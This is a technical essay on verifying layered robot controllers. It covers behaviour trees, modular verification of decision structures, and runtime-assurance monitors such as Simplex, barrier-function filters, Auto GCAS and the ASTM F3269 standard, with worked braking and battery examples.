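The root of the tree regularly sends out a signal called a tick. A node runs only when a tick reaches it, and it immediately returns one of three statuses to the node above:

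- **Success**, if it has achieved its goal
- **Failure**, if it cannot
- **Running**, if it is still working

The two most important kinds of inner node, Sequence and Fallback, pass the tick to their children from left to right. A Sequence moves on to the next child only if the current one returns Success, and a Fallback only if it returns Failure. Otherwise, the node stops and returns that child's status. Some leaves are conditions, such as "ball close", which return Success or Failure but never Running.

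Suppose a robot is carrying a ball to a bin when somebody takes the ball and drops it on the floor. At the next tick, "ball close" returns Failure, so the tick reaches the action that approaches the ball instead of the one that drives to the bin. The designer did not have to write a rule for this case. An override in this kind of tree has no time constant, because the tree chooses again at every tick.

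Colledanchise and Ögren show how to write a subsumption architecture as a Fallback. In their example, a robot has three behaviours, in falling order of priority:

Fallback(Stop if overheated, Recharge if needed, Do other tasks)

Each behaviour returns Running when it needs to control the robot and Failure when it does not. None of them ever returns Success. The Fallback therefore gives control to the leftmost behaviour that needs it:

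| Stop if overheated | Recharge if needed | Do other tasks | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Either | Either | Stops |
| Failure | Running | Either | Recharges |
| Failure | Failure | Running | Other tasks |
| Failure | Failure | Failure | Nothing |

The proof that the two are equivalent is a few lines long, but it covers only a version of subsumption close to Connell's silent modules, in which each behaviour either asks for control or does not. This version leaves out Brooks's timers and his wires to modules inside a layer.

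In this translation, Failure means "not needed" rather than "broken". If Recharge returns Failure because it cannot find the charger, the robot carries on with other tasks until its battery is empty. Sequence(Guarantee power supply, Do other tasks) avoids this while keeping the same priority, because the other tasks run only after the first behaviour returns Success.

### Teleo-reactive programs

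The Stanford researcher Nils Nilsson had proposed another strict form of priority in 1994. A teleo-reactive program is a list of rules, each with a condition and an action. The robot repeatedly scans the list from the top and carries out the action of the first rule whose condition is true. This program takes a robot to a place when there are no obstacles:

1. At the destination → do nothing
2. Facing the destination → go forwards
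3. Otherwise → rotate

Each action is meant to make a condition higher up the list true. Rotating makes the robot face the destination, and going forwards gets it there. A behaviour tree can reproduce any such list with a Fallback whose children are Sequences, each made of one condition and one action.

Nilsson stated that a program of this kind reaches its goal if some rule always applies, each action leads to a higher condition, and the sensors and motors make no errors. Colledanchise and Ögren call the proof incomplete because it omits the region of attraction, the set of states from which an action reaches its goal without leaving that set. If an action starts outside such a region, it could take the robot out of the condition that triggered it before reaching its goal, and the robot might then keep switching between two rules.

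Colledanchise and Ögren's own rule for a Fallback closes this gap. If the second behaviour finishes inside the first one's region of attraction, the pair reaches the first one's goal within the sum of their time limits. In their example, a humanoid robot must get home from any posture. Walking takes at most 10 seconds but requires the robot to be upright. Standing up from sitting takes at most 4 seconds, and sitting up from lying takes at most 10. Each action ends where the next can begin, so the robot gets home within 24 seconds. This is a liveness property with a deadline, derived from facts about single behaviours. It assumes that every action works reliably, which they call "fairly strong", given that their humanoid's grasp is somewhat unreliable.

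### How far one step may go

For safety, Colledanchise and Ögren treat the robot and its surroundings as a point *x* in a space of possible states. *O* is the set of states to avoid and *I* is a set of starting states. They then define two properties:

- A behaviour is **safe** if the state never enters *O* after starting anywhere in *I*.
- A behaviour is **safeguarding** with margin *d* if it is safe, reaches its success region *S* within a fixed time from anywhere in *I*, and *I* surrounds *S*. Surrounding means that every reachable state outside *S*, but within a distance *d* of it, is in *I*.

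A Sequence with a safeguarding behaviour first and any other behaviour second is safe if no single step of the second behaviour moves the state by *d* or more. The second behaviour acts only while the state is in *S*. If a step takes the state out of *S*, the new state is less than *d* from *S* and so lies in *I*. The safeguarding behaviour then takes over and brings the state back to *S* without letting it enter *O*.

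Without the limit, one step of the second behaviour could carry the state from *S* across *I* into *O*. The tree checks the state only at each tick, so the safeguarding behaviour would get control too late.

In their battery example, the robot works up to 100 units from its charger. Guarantee power supply takes over when the battery falls to 20 percent. Each step of ten seconds brings the robot one unit closer and uses 0.1 percent of the battery, so the longest trip home uses 10 percent. The margin *d* is 5. The other tasks therefore can't take the battery from above 20 percent to below 15 in one step, and the robot gets home with at least 5 percent left. A task that used 25 percent in a single step could empty the battery between two ticks. (At one point the book's proof gives the margin as 10, which is too generous, since a robot 100 units away with 10 percent left would arrive with an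 empty battery.)

The result applies however complicated the second behaviour is. Colledanchise and Ögren use it for a larger tree in which a humanoid robot takes commands from people and plays ball games. They do not need to examine the games to conclude that the robot will not run out of power. A certifier would like this kind of result, because adding a game does not require a new argument about the battery.

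But the second behaviour is still constrained, because the margin has to hold for every reachable state, and a new behaviour can make new states reachable. Colledanchise and Ögren point out that a robot allowed to go further than 100 units might be unable to get back. A task that took it 250 units away in tiny steps would stay within the step limit, but the trip home would use 25 percent of the battery.

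This can easily happen with the hospital robot. If the robot and a person approach each other at 1.0 m/s each, Stop must begin braking with a gap of at least 1.5 m. It triggers at 2.0 m, so the step may be as large as 0.5 m.

Follow drives at 1.4 m/s and closes the gap by only 0.48 m in the 0.2 seconds Stop takes to react, so it stays within this limit. The robot is still unsafe, because Stop was safeguarding only for speeds up to 1.0 m/s. The formal definition makes it clear what to calculate, but the designer still has to recalculate the margin for every speed the robot can now reach, which is the same as showing that Stop always takes control inside its region of validity.

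The step also includes any change in the surroundings between ticks, such as the 0.2 m the person moves in this example. If a new behaviour slows the computer so that ticks come a third as often, each step grows about threefold.

The lemma rules out only the dangerous states that the first behaviour guards against. Suppose the tree is Sequence(Guarantee power supply, Avoid people, Deliver). The robot will not run out of power, but when the battery is low, it drives to the charger while Avoid people is inactive. If Avoid people comes first, a crowd could keep the robot from its charger until the battery is empty. A proof of safety against both hazards would have to show that each behaviour respects the other's limits.

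A safe combination can still switch back and forth between behaviours. In one of the book's examples, a drone's first behaviour keeps it above 1,000 feet while the second flies a mission. If the mission leads downwards, the two may alternate at every tick near that height. Colledanchise and Ögren's test rules out this chattering at a point on the boundary if at least one of the two behaviours moves the state away from the boundary there.

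### Modules with one way in

Colledanchise and Ögren's results and Brooks's method both depend on treating part of a controller as a unit, but neither defines exactly which parts qualify. *On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification* (Biggar, Zamani and Shames, 2020) gives a definition that covers behaviour trees, teleo-reactive programs and several other designs.

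They translate each design into a decision structure, a diagram of actions joined by arrows, with one starting point and no loops. Each arrow has a label, which is a value that the action at its tail can return. To choose an action, the controller begins at the starting point and follows the arrow whose label matches the value returned there. It repeats this until it reaches an action with no matching arrow, and the robot carries out that action. The three-part Fallback becomes a straight line:

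Stop if overheated —*f*→ Recharge if needed —*f*→ Do other tasks

Here *f* stands for Failure. A module is a group of actions that itself forms a decision structure and meets two conditions:

- Every arrow into the group from outside goes to the group's own starting point.
- If an arrow labelled *r* leaves the group for some outside action, every action in the group has an arrow labelled *r*, which leads either to that same outside action or to another action in the group.

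Biggar and colleagues compare a module to a function in a computer program. The rest of the program enters the function at one place, and what happens afterwards depends only on the value the function returns, not on which line produced that value.

In the straight line above, Recharge and Do other tasks form a module, and so do Stop and Recharge. Suppose a designer adds one arrow, so that a robot that is warm but not overheated goes straight from Stop to Do other tasks. This arrow enters the first module at Do other tasks instead of at Recharge, and it leaves the second with a label that no arrow from Recharge has. The only modules left are then the single actions and the whole structure.

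Biggar and colleagues prove that every decision structure divides into nested modules in one standard way, and that a program can find these modules quickly. The division depends only on the arrows, not on the layers the designer had in mind, so two engineers analysing the same structure will draw the same boundaries. The paper also defines essential complexity, a measure that is 1 for a behaviour tree of any size and higher for structures with parts that don't break down into straight lines. The extra arrow raises essential complexity from 1 to 2.

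### Changing a module without starting again

Some tests can show that an engineer may replace one action in a verified controller with another and the controller will still meet its specification. In their main theorem, Biggar and colleagues prove that every such test for a single action has a counterpart for a whole module. A change inside a module therefore has no wider effect than a change to one action, whichever deterministic verification method the engineer uses.

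In their example of such a test, the new action must guarantee everything the old one did and return each value that matters in the same circumstances as the old one. If it passes, the engineer can replace the old action with the new one without looking at the rest of the controller or even knowing the specification. Biggar and colleagues hope this will let engineers build libraries of verified behaviours.

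To use the test, the engineer needs a model of each action, written as a formula about what happens once the controller selects it. If *φ*₁ to *φ*ₙ are the models of *n* actions and *C*ᵢ is the condition under which the controller selects action *i*, the model of the whole controller is

*Ψ* = (*C*₁ ∧ *φ*₁) ∨ (*C*₂ ∧ *φ*₂) ∨ … ∨ (*C*ₙ ∧ *φ*ₙ)

A program then checks whether the specification follows from this formula, the starting conditions and a set of rules about the world.

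Their worked example is a solar-powered drone that waits for a target, flies there and takes a photograph. Seven variables describe the drone and its surroundings: battery, weather, altitude, light, whether it is at the target, whether it has been given one, and whether it has the photograph. They allow 864 combinations. The specification has three parts:

- The drone is on the ground whenever its battery is empty.
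- In a storm, it is either on the ground or at high altitude.
- It eventually takes the photograph.

The first controller checked the weather, then the battery, and then whether there was a target. The checking program, Spot, found a run in which it was windy and the battery was low. The controller chose the action for avoiding bad weather, which can take the drone higher, and the battery ran out in the air. Biggar and colleagues moved the battery check to the front. Spot then found that a drone with a low battery would land and never take off again. They added an action that makes the drone climb, and this third controller met the whole specification.

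The three counterexample-driven versions required checking the complete controller. Biggar and colleagues then replaced a seven-node module covering the battery, the weather and the light, and had to compare only the old module with the new one. In a second replacement, they did not require the return values to match. They justified this informally and omitted the proof. The final controller has an essential complexity of 1, so an engineer can draw it as a generalised behaviour tree, which adds a fourth status to Success, Failure and Running. The battery check, for example, returns this status when the charge is at the middle level.

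The researchers concede that the replaced modules were not much smaller than the whole controller, so the example demonstrates the method but not a large saving. The amount of work the theorem saves depends on which actions change. Changing the actions for flying to the target and climbing affects a module containing only those two, while changing the actions for flying to the target and taking the photograph affects a module of five. If the smallest module that contains a change is the entire controller, the engineer has to verify everything again.

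### The models have to be true

The drone's guarantee depends on how accurately the formulas describe its actions. In the model, a drone that lands is on the ground in the next state, and the battery falls by at most one level per state. A real high-altitude aircraft may take hours to come down. If its battery can go from low to empty in that time, it could lose power in the air even though Spot found no such run. The guarantee of a photograph also assumes that the weather eventually becomes calm and the light bright, and that both stay that way.

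Correct models can expose hidden limits. The wheeled robot that hit an obstacle at 0.92 m/s had a Stop behaviour that worked only up to about 1.23 m/s. A formula stating that the robot always stops before contact would be false, and a proof that used it would be worthless. A true formula would limit the claim to speeds up to 1.23 m/s. The proof would then require every driving behaviour to guarantee a speed below that limit, and a faster delivery behaviour would fail the replacement test because it would not guarantee everything the old one did. An engineer still has to find the limit, but once it is written into the formula, nobody can drop it by accident.

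Verification also needs to account for sensing errors. Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2021), in *An expressiveness hierarchy of Behavior Trees and related architectures*, note that the controller's inputs, such as "wall ahead", come from other programs that can be wrong. A robot whose behaviour tree correctly gives priority to stopping will still drive into a wall if "wall ahead" is false when a wall is there.

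### Choosing without memory

The theorem about modules also assumes that the controller has no memory, so the same inputs always lead to the same choice. This makes the robot easier to predict, but some tasks need a record of past events.

*A principled analysis of Behavior Trees and their generalisations* (Biggar, Zamani and Shames, 2020) describes a simple tree that recharges a robot whenever its battery is below 10 percent. The robot would leave the charger as soon as the battery passed 10 percent, work for a moment and go back. An extra variable that records that the robot is recharging fixes this. Colledanchise and Ögren's power behaviour doesn't need the variable because it uses the robot's position instead. A robot at the charger keeps charging to 100 percent, and a robot elsewhere goes to charge only if its battery is at 20 percent or below.

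A robot cannot always replace a stored record with a check on something it can observe. Biggar and colleagues prove that a behaviour tree without extra variables cannot, in general, reproduce what a state machine does with the same conditions and actions. Adding variables makes this possible but also makes the tree harder to read, which removes part of the reason for using one.

Brooks's suppression timers are a form of memory, so the robot may respond differently to the same sensor reading depending on whether a suppression has run out. An engineer could fit a timer into a decision structure by adding the time remaining as an input, but every behaviour that sets or reads the timer would then depend on the others in a way the structure's arrows do not show.

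A visible condition is often better than a timer. The warehouse robot that muted obstacle avoidance for five seconds to get through a plastic curtain drove on another 1.5 m without protection. If the tree mutes avoidance only while the robot is between the door posts, protection returns at the right place whatever the robot's speed, provided the robot can detect the posts.

### Giving up the inside wires

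Brooks's layers fail the definition of a module for the same reason as the three-part example with the extra arrow. On the 1986 robot, Avoid sent its commands to one module inside level 0 and read the force from another. Level 0 therefore had more than one way in, and information left it by a route other than a returned value. The match is loose, because Brooks's modules run at the same time and exchange data, whereas a decision structure selects one action, but the consequence for verification is the same. An engineer could rewrite level 0 so that it avoided obstacles exactly as before and still break level 1, for instance by changing the scale of the force. Hartley and Pipitone complained about this problem when small changes in the lower layers forced them to redesign their aircraft controller.

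Giving up such wires can make it harder to reuse parts of a lower layer. They let Brooks replace the steering of level 0 while keeping its emergency halt, and reuse the force it had already calculated. In a tree, the designer can put the halt first in a Sequence, which protects it from everything that follows and is probably an improvement. But each behaviour must calculate the force separately or read it from shared memory, and shared memory brings back the dependence that the strict interface was supposed to remove.

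Stricter rules also take away some of the designer's freedom to run behaviours at the same time. Behaviour trees have a Parallel node for this, but Colledanchise and Ögren's results for it require the children to control separate parts of the robot, such as the wheels and the head. Biggar and colleagues leave Parallel nodes out of their proofs because of the difficulties of concurrency. Brooks's robot could lose a higher layer and keep running the lower ones, but in a behaviour tree one program sends out all the ticks. If that program crashes, no behaviour receives any, including the one meant to stop the robot, so the motors need their own way of stopping when commands cease.

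For most robots, stricter rules seem worth the restrictions, because engineers can read priorities from a diagram and have less to check after many changes. Designers can still lose these benefits. Biggar and colleagues cite a complaint by Anguelov, who has written about behaviour trees in games, that widespread misuse has produced trees so large that developers can hardly extend them without breaking something.

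## Can a runtime monitor stand in for verifying the layers?

A behaviour tree makes it easier to see which behaviour has control, but a proof still needs an accurate model of every behaviour that can drive the robot. A runtime monitor avoids most of this modelling. Engineers leave the complicated layers unverified and verify a small component that sits between them and the motors and overrides their commands when a safety condition is about to fail. The monitor treats a subsumption controller as a single source of commands, regardless of how conflicts between layers are resolved.

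Control engineers call this approach runtime assurance. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that a monitor does not become harder to verify as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when they change the controller. With such a monitor, the hospital robot's developers could add Follow without arguing claim D again from the beginning. Hobbs and colleagues also caution that a monitor should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

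### The Simplex scheme

The best-known design, Simplex, has three parts. The main controller does the robot's job, and may be a stack of layers, a neural network or a human pilot. The backup controller is simple enough to verify, and often only stops the robot. The decision module runs at regular intervals and passes one of the two controllers' commands to the motors.

The module must act before the robot breaks a safety rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 mph, which has not hit anything yet but is certain to. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes admissible states, which satisfy every safety constraint now, from recoverable states. From a recoverable state, the backup can keep the robot in recoverable states forever.

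At each check, the scheme works as follows:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts the state the robot would be in at the next check if it followed that command.
3. If the predicted state is recoverable, the command goes to the motors.
4. Otherwise, the backup's command goes to the motors instead.

Suppose the robot is in a recoverable state. If the main controller's command goes through, the next state is recoverable because the module has just checked that it is. If the backup takes over, the next state is recoverable by definition. A robot that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in recoverable states. The engineer has to show that the backup can still recover, whatever the main controller does before the next check.

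In this example, the wheeled robot brakes at 1 m/s², its motors can accelerate it at 0.5 m/s², and the module checks every 0.2 seconds. If the robot is moving at 1.0 m/s and the main controller commands it to hold that speed, it will travel 0.2 m before the next check and then need 0.5 m to brake. The module can therefore allow the command if the obstacle is at least 0.7 m away.

Some decision modules do not examine the command, so they must allow for the worst one. A robot moving at 1.0 m/s could then reach 1.1 m/s and travel 0.21 m before the next check, and would need another 0.605 m to brake, for a total of about 0.82 m. At 1.5 m/s, the same calculation gives about 1.59 m. The required distance grows with speed, but the Stop behaviour that failed at 1.5 m/s always triggered at 1.0 m. The calculation would also have to include the distance travelled before the brakes respond.

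The module also needs a rule for returning control. If it returns control as soon as the main controller's command passes the test, the robot may switch back and forth many times a second, which engineers call chattering. Hobbs and colleagues describe latched designs, which keep the backup in control until the robot meets a separate release condition. The safety case should cover that condition too, since the Cruise taxi caused further harm after it had stopped.

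### When nobody can calculate the recoverable states

For braking in a straight line, a simple formula gives the recoverable states. For an aircraft or a many-jointed arm, Hobbs and colleagues note that the usual methods of computing these states either become impractical or find far fewer than there are, so the monitor intervenes too early. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) likewise concludes that a switching rule can only be as good as engineers' knowledge of the backup's recoverable region.

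One way around this is to simulate the backup at every check. The decision module predicts the next state, runs the backup forward from there in a model, and allows the main controller's command only if the simulated path stays safe and ends in a state the robot can maintain. That state could be a standstill for a ground robot or circling flight for a fixed-wing aircraft. The simulation needs fast computers, and small errors in the model matter more the longer the path is. The simulation also tests only sampled points along the path, so it could miss a brief violation between two of them.

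*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses runtime checks so that the backup doesn't have to be verified in advance. At each step, the backup proposes a path to safety. If the path fails the check, the robot follows the most recent one that passed. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding, even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. The program that checks the paths and its model of the aircraft must be verified instead.

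### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Switching can be abrupt. If the delivery layer commands a speed that is slightly too high, Simplex may brake as hard as it would for a serious error. A control barrier function lets a monitor change the command only as much as needed for safety.

The engineer chooses a function *h* of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The monitor then permits only commands that satisfy

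d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*·*h*

where *α* is a positive constant. Far from the edge, *h* may fall quickly. At the edge, it may not fall at all. If the condition always holds, *h* can shrink only as fast as an exponential decay, so it never drops below zero.

Let *h* be the distance left before the robot reaches its minimum gap from a person. The distance *h* may fall no faster than *αh*, which is 0.3 m/s when *h* = 0.6 m and *α* = 0.5 per second.

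If the person is standing still, the robot may therefore approach at no more than 0.3 m/s. A program called a safety filter picks the permitted command closest to the one the main controller requested. It reduces a request for 1.5 m/s straight ahead to 0.3 m/s and leaves a request to drive sideways unchanged.

The robot's brakes must always be able to satisfy the condition. In this example, the filter decelerates the robot at *α* times its speed. If the robot is moving at 1.5 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s², *α* can be at most 1/1.5, or about 0.67 per second. The filter then starts to slow the robot 2.25 m from the minimum gap, twice the 1.125 m that full braking would need. A designer can make the filter brake later by including speed in the function, for example *h* = distance − *v*²/(2*a*), but the robot then brakes harder.

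Hobbs and colleagues say such filters prevent chattering, because small changes in the robot's state produce small changes in the command. The 2026 Simplex paper lists chattering as a weakness of safety filters. Both could be right, since the smoothness holds for an ideal filter that acts continuously, while a real one acts in steps on noisy readings.

### Twenty-two rules for a sorting robot

A monitor can only enforce conditions that somebody has written down. In *Building Safer Robots* (2012), Woodman, Winfield, Harper and colleagues derived those conditions from a hazard analysis. They worked through each of the robot's functions with a set of prompting words, then used their own checklist, covering hazards such as rugs that slip, glass walkways, vandals and children who climb on the robot.

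Each resulting requirement that software could meet became a rule called a safety policy. Each rule reads sensors or the robot's state and allows, slows or stops particular motors. The rule layer has priority over the task controllers. Those controllers can read the list of active restrictions, so when a rule blocks the path to an object, the program can select another controller to drive round the obstruction.

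The test robot was a simulated PeopleBot, a wheeled machine with a gripper. It picked up parts, inspected them and put them on one of two conveyors. In a second version of the task, it took parts from a person. The analysis produced 22 policies, of which three aborted the task, 14 stopped some or all of the motors and five slowed them. Seven of the policies came from the checklist, including rules for a wet floor and for somebody unexpectedly adding weight to the robot.

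Woodman and colleagues then injected faults. In one run, 72 seconds into the task, they inserted a command to drive forward while the robot was standing at a table. The "At table" policy was active, and the system rejected the command. They acknowledge that this was expected, because the rule always blocks forward movement when the robot detects a table. The trial is decent evidence that the override works, but it involved only one faulty command and cannot show whether 22 rules are enough.

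Other trials used an ultrasonic sensor and a rule to stop the robot if an obstacle was closer than 200 mm or if confidence in the reading was below 0.7. Two false readings 50 milliseconds apart pushed the confidence below 0.7, and a complete sensor failure set it to −999. Woodman and colleagues report that the stop triggered after the false readings, and they describe the sensor failure as handled the same way.

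The printed rule would not stop the robot if its sensor failed. It triggers a stop only when the distance is below 200 mm *and* the confidence is at least 0.7. With a dead sensor, the confidence condition is false, so the robot keeps moving. The general template avoids this problem by allowing movement only when every condition holds. The printed rule may be a slip, but a reviewer would have to notice it, and that would be harder in a rule with more than two conditions.

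The confidence score is flawed too, because it does not detect a stuck sensor. It starts at twice the required level and falls as repeated readings disagree. A sensor stuck at 1,000 mm gives identical readings, so its score stays at the maximum, and the monitor would let the robot drive into anything in front of it.

Detecting a person and restricting the motors took 218 milliseconds on average over 20 trials. The robot moved at no more than 0.15 m/s, so it covered at most about 33 mm in that time. At the 1.4 m/s of the hospital robot's Follow behaviour, a robot would cover about 0.31 m. A proof would also need the longest possible delay, which an average does not provide.

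### Generating the rules automatically

Writing such rules by hand is error-prone, and researchers at LAAS, the Toulouse laboratory behind the rover Dala, have automated part of the work. Their method, described in *SMOF* (Machin, Guiochet and colleagues, 2018), starts from a hazard analysis that identifies conditions the robot must never break, such as "the arm is not extended while the base is moving fast".

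The engineer divides the range of each measured quantity into safe values, forbidden values and a margin between them. States in the margin are warning states. The engineer also lists what the monitor can do, such as braking or blocking the arm. Software then searches for a set of actions to take in the warning states and uses a model checker to test each candidate. A candidate must keep the robot out of the forbidden states while still letting it reach the states it needs for its work. Without the second requirement, the software could propose a monitor that never lets the robot move.

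The team applied the method to an industrial mobile robot that has an arm and is designed to work beside people. The result still depends on how wide the warning margins are. If the robot can gain 0.1 m/s between two checks, a margin narrower than that could let it go straight from a safe speed to a forbidden one.

### Auto GCAS

The best-known service record for such a monitor is that of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter. The system predicts the path the aircraft would take if it started a recovery now. If that path comes too close to the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. In this case the main controller is the pilot.

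Hobbs and colleagues report that in May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS took control and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin helped develop the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), and its page *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. Parts of the page date from about 2019, so the totals may now be higher. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* gives the same number of F-16s and adds three F-22s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of crashes in which a pilot flies a controllable F-16 into the ground. Such crashes cause three-quarters of F-16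 fatalities.

This is strong evidence that a monitor can rescue a machine from a main controller that has failed completely. The counts do not give a failure rate, because they omit the occasions when the system should have acted and didn't. Counting a save also means judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, and when equipment it relies on has failed. The pilot can also turn it off. Hobbs and colleagues report that this ranking was critical to the system's acceptance, and that one pilot thought a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make other pilots switch it off.

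To set the threshold, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, and chose 1.5 seconds based on these flights. An alert pilot would already have acted by the time less than 1.5 seconds remain for a successful recovery, so an intervention after that point does not count as a nuisance.

This problem is harder for an indoor robot, because the robot constantly passes close to harmless things. Suppose a hospital robot passes 1,000 people and objects a day and its monitor stops needlessly for one in 100. That is ten needless stops a day. If a real emergency occurs once a month, there are about 300 needless stops for each one. Staff may start pushing the robot along or ask for a less sensitive setting. Uber added its one-second braking delay for much the same reason.

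### What ASTM F3269 requires

The standards body ASTM International has turned this approach into a standard for unmanned aircraft. The current edition is F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM lists it as active, and a 2026 volume list from the Japanese Standards Association still includes it.

The standard calls the unverified part the complex function, and requires four other components:

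| Component | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Input manager | Check incoming data for errors and inconsistencies before the other components use it |
| Safety monitor | Detect behaviour that will take the aircraft out of a safe state, and select exactly one source of commands at a time |
| Switch | Pass on only the selected source, and accept selections only from the safety monitor |
| Recovery function | Have a command ready whenever the monitor selects it, and keep the aircraft within set bounds |

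Developers must build these components as rigorously as a safety assessment requires. They must also account for every delay from sensor input to the end of recovery, prevent harmful jolts at each switch, and detect failures in the components.

The standard also defines where the protection applies. If *D*ᴿ is the set of states from which at least one recovery function works, and *D*ᴹ is the set in which at least one monitor can detect trouble, the system covers only

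*D* = *D*ᴿ ∩ *D*ᴹ

and developers may use it only there. *D*ᴿ plays much the same role as a region of validity. A designer should still check that the monitor and the recovery function that overlap at a given point deal with the same hazard, since the formula does not.

The standard recommends, but does not require, keeping false-alarm rates acceptable, avoiding chattering, and not using a monitor to make up for a badly designed main function. It applies to aircraft, so a maker of ground robots can borrow its structure but can't claim certification from it.

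### A delivery robot in Schleswig-Holstein

Ground robots have begun to pass official assessments with a monitor as part of their safety concept. *A microservice based control architecture for mobile robots in safety-critical applications* (Schrick, Hinckeldeyn et al., 2025) describes a robot from Hamburg University of Technology that carried internal mail between local government offices on public roads and pavements.

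Each of the robot's functions, such as driving, sounding the horn or finding its position, runs as a separate program. A central program called Mission Control records which state the robot is in and broadcasts which functions that state needs. A diagnostics program runs in all 13 states. If it reports a fault, Mission Control moves the robot from any state into a single error state and keeps it there until every fault has cleared. When the remote control loses its connection, for example, the robot turns off remote driving but keeps the horn and positioning available.

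The robot passed both steps of an assessment by TÜV Nord, a German inspection agency. The assessment covered the whole safety concept, which included a human operator who could stop the robot at any time, as German law then required. It is therefore weak evidence about what the software could do alone.

The architecture also differs from Simplex in that its diagnostics check whether components are working, whereas a Simplex module calculates whether the robot can still recover. If a delivery layer drove too fast with every component healthy, the diagnostics as described would not detect the problem. Schrick and colleagues acknowledge that Mission Control is a single point of failure, since a fault there or in the computer that runs it can disable the whole robot. They are working on a version without this weakness.

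### Losing the monitor along with everything else

A monitor needs sensors, power and computing time, and often shares them with the controller it is supposed to override. In an example from Woodman and colleagues, a speed sensor reads too low, so the controller accelerates, and the monitor, which uses the same sensor, detects no fault. Likewise, if three layers share one sonar ring, a fault in the ring makes all three fail.

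An electrical fault disabled the monitor, Auto GCAS, on an F-16 that crashed in South Korea. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* dates the crash to 6 May 2023. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that part of the aircraft's electrical power failed 11 seconds after take-off. In less than 30 seconds, the aircraft had begun losing essential systems, including Auto GCAS and the navigation system that shows the pilot where the horizon is. Auto GCAS is meant to help pilots who cannot tell up from down, but the same fault disabled both it and the instruments that pilots use to orient themselves.

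Designers can give the monitor its own sensors and power supply, but this adds expense and weight. They can also design it not to act on bad data. Auto GCAS, for example, stays inactive when its navigation fails, because otherwise it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. This is the right choice for an aircraft with a conscious pilot, but a driverless robot has nobody to take over when its monitor switches itself off, so it should normally stop.

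### Learned policies under a monitor

Monitors have become more important as robots have begun to run learned policies, which are controllers trained from data or by trial and error. No engineer can read such a policy line by line. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) pairs a path-following controller trained by reinforcement learning with a verified fallback. The tests were mostly in simulation, with some preliminary field trials.

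Simplex depends on the decision module having accurate information about where obstacles are. In many robots, a learned vision system supplies that information, and if it misses a person, the learned controller and the fallback both act on the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies Simplex to perception instead of control. Running several copies of a learned component helps little, because the copies tend to make the same errors, so the design relies on different algorithms or kinds of sensor. The learned and safety-oriented sides also share information to avoid needless interventions. The safety-oriented side can send information to the learned side without being corrupted, but any information it receives from the learned side needs its own safety argument.

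*SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) adds a barrier-function filter to a Unitree G1 humanoid that walks under a learned policy. The filter accounts for the difference between commanded and actual movement, using a model built from recordings of the robot walking. The robot avoided obstacles indoors and outdoors. The guarantee is probabilistic and depends on how well the recordings represent the places where the robot walks.

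In this design, the filter adjusts the velocity that the walking policy is asked to follow, so the learned policy is still between the filter and the motors. A Simplex switch could replace a faulty policy with a verified one, but this filter can only give the policy safer velocity commands and rely on it to keep the robot upright.

### A robot that cannot simply stop

The hospital robot's backup is easy to design because a wheeled robot with its brakes on is usually safe. A humanoid or a two-wheeled balancing robot has to keep moving its joints or wheels to stay up, so cutting the power makes it fall. If a humanoid is modelled as a weight one metre above its ankles, leaning by one degree, it will lean by 45 degrees about a second and a half after losing power, which gives a person standing beside it little time to move.

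IEC 60204-1, the standard for machines' electrical equipment, allows an emergency stop either to cut the power at once or to bring the machine to a controlled halt before cutting it. A humanoid could use the second option by crouching or sitting down. But its balance controller, which may be the learned policy that caused the emergency, has to keep working until the robot is on the ground. Engineers would need a second balance controller that they can verify, and would have to show that it can take over from any posture the first one might leave the robot in.

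In 2025 ISO's robotics committee was drafting ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial mobile robots that must actively control their stability. That year an IEEE study group on humanoid robots also named stability as one of the areas that most needed standards. Until such standards are in force, makers can keep people far enough away that a falling robot can't hit them, as they already keep people away from large industrial arms, but this removes much of the reason for building a robot that can work among people.

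### Monitors that disagree

Most robots have more than one hazard, and the requirements of several monitors can conflict. Suppose one monitor forbids the hospital robot to move while a person is within two metres, and another requires it to leave a fire doorway within ten seconds. If somebody is standing beside the robot in the doorway, it cannot satisfy both. This is the same arbitration problem that recurred with Harper and Winfield's protection modules.

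Woodman and colleagues' software checks every pair of safety policies for contradictions before the robot runs, but it can't find conflicts that involve three or more policies. During operation, the robot follows the most severe restriction, and if two restrictions contradict each other, it stops. Stopping works for a slow wheeled robot in a workshop, but not for an aircraft in flight.

Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. One architecture, EVAA, keeps the monitors separate and handles the most critical danger first, so the aircraft may leave its airspace to avoid the ground. Another, Auto ICAS, combines protection against the ground and other aircraft in one system, and chooses only manoeuvres that avoid both. The combined system finds better solutions but costs much more to develop. Separate monitors are easier to verify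 and replace, but they depend more on the component that chooses between them.

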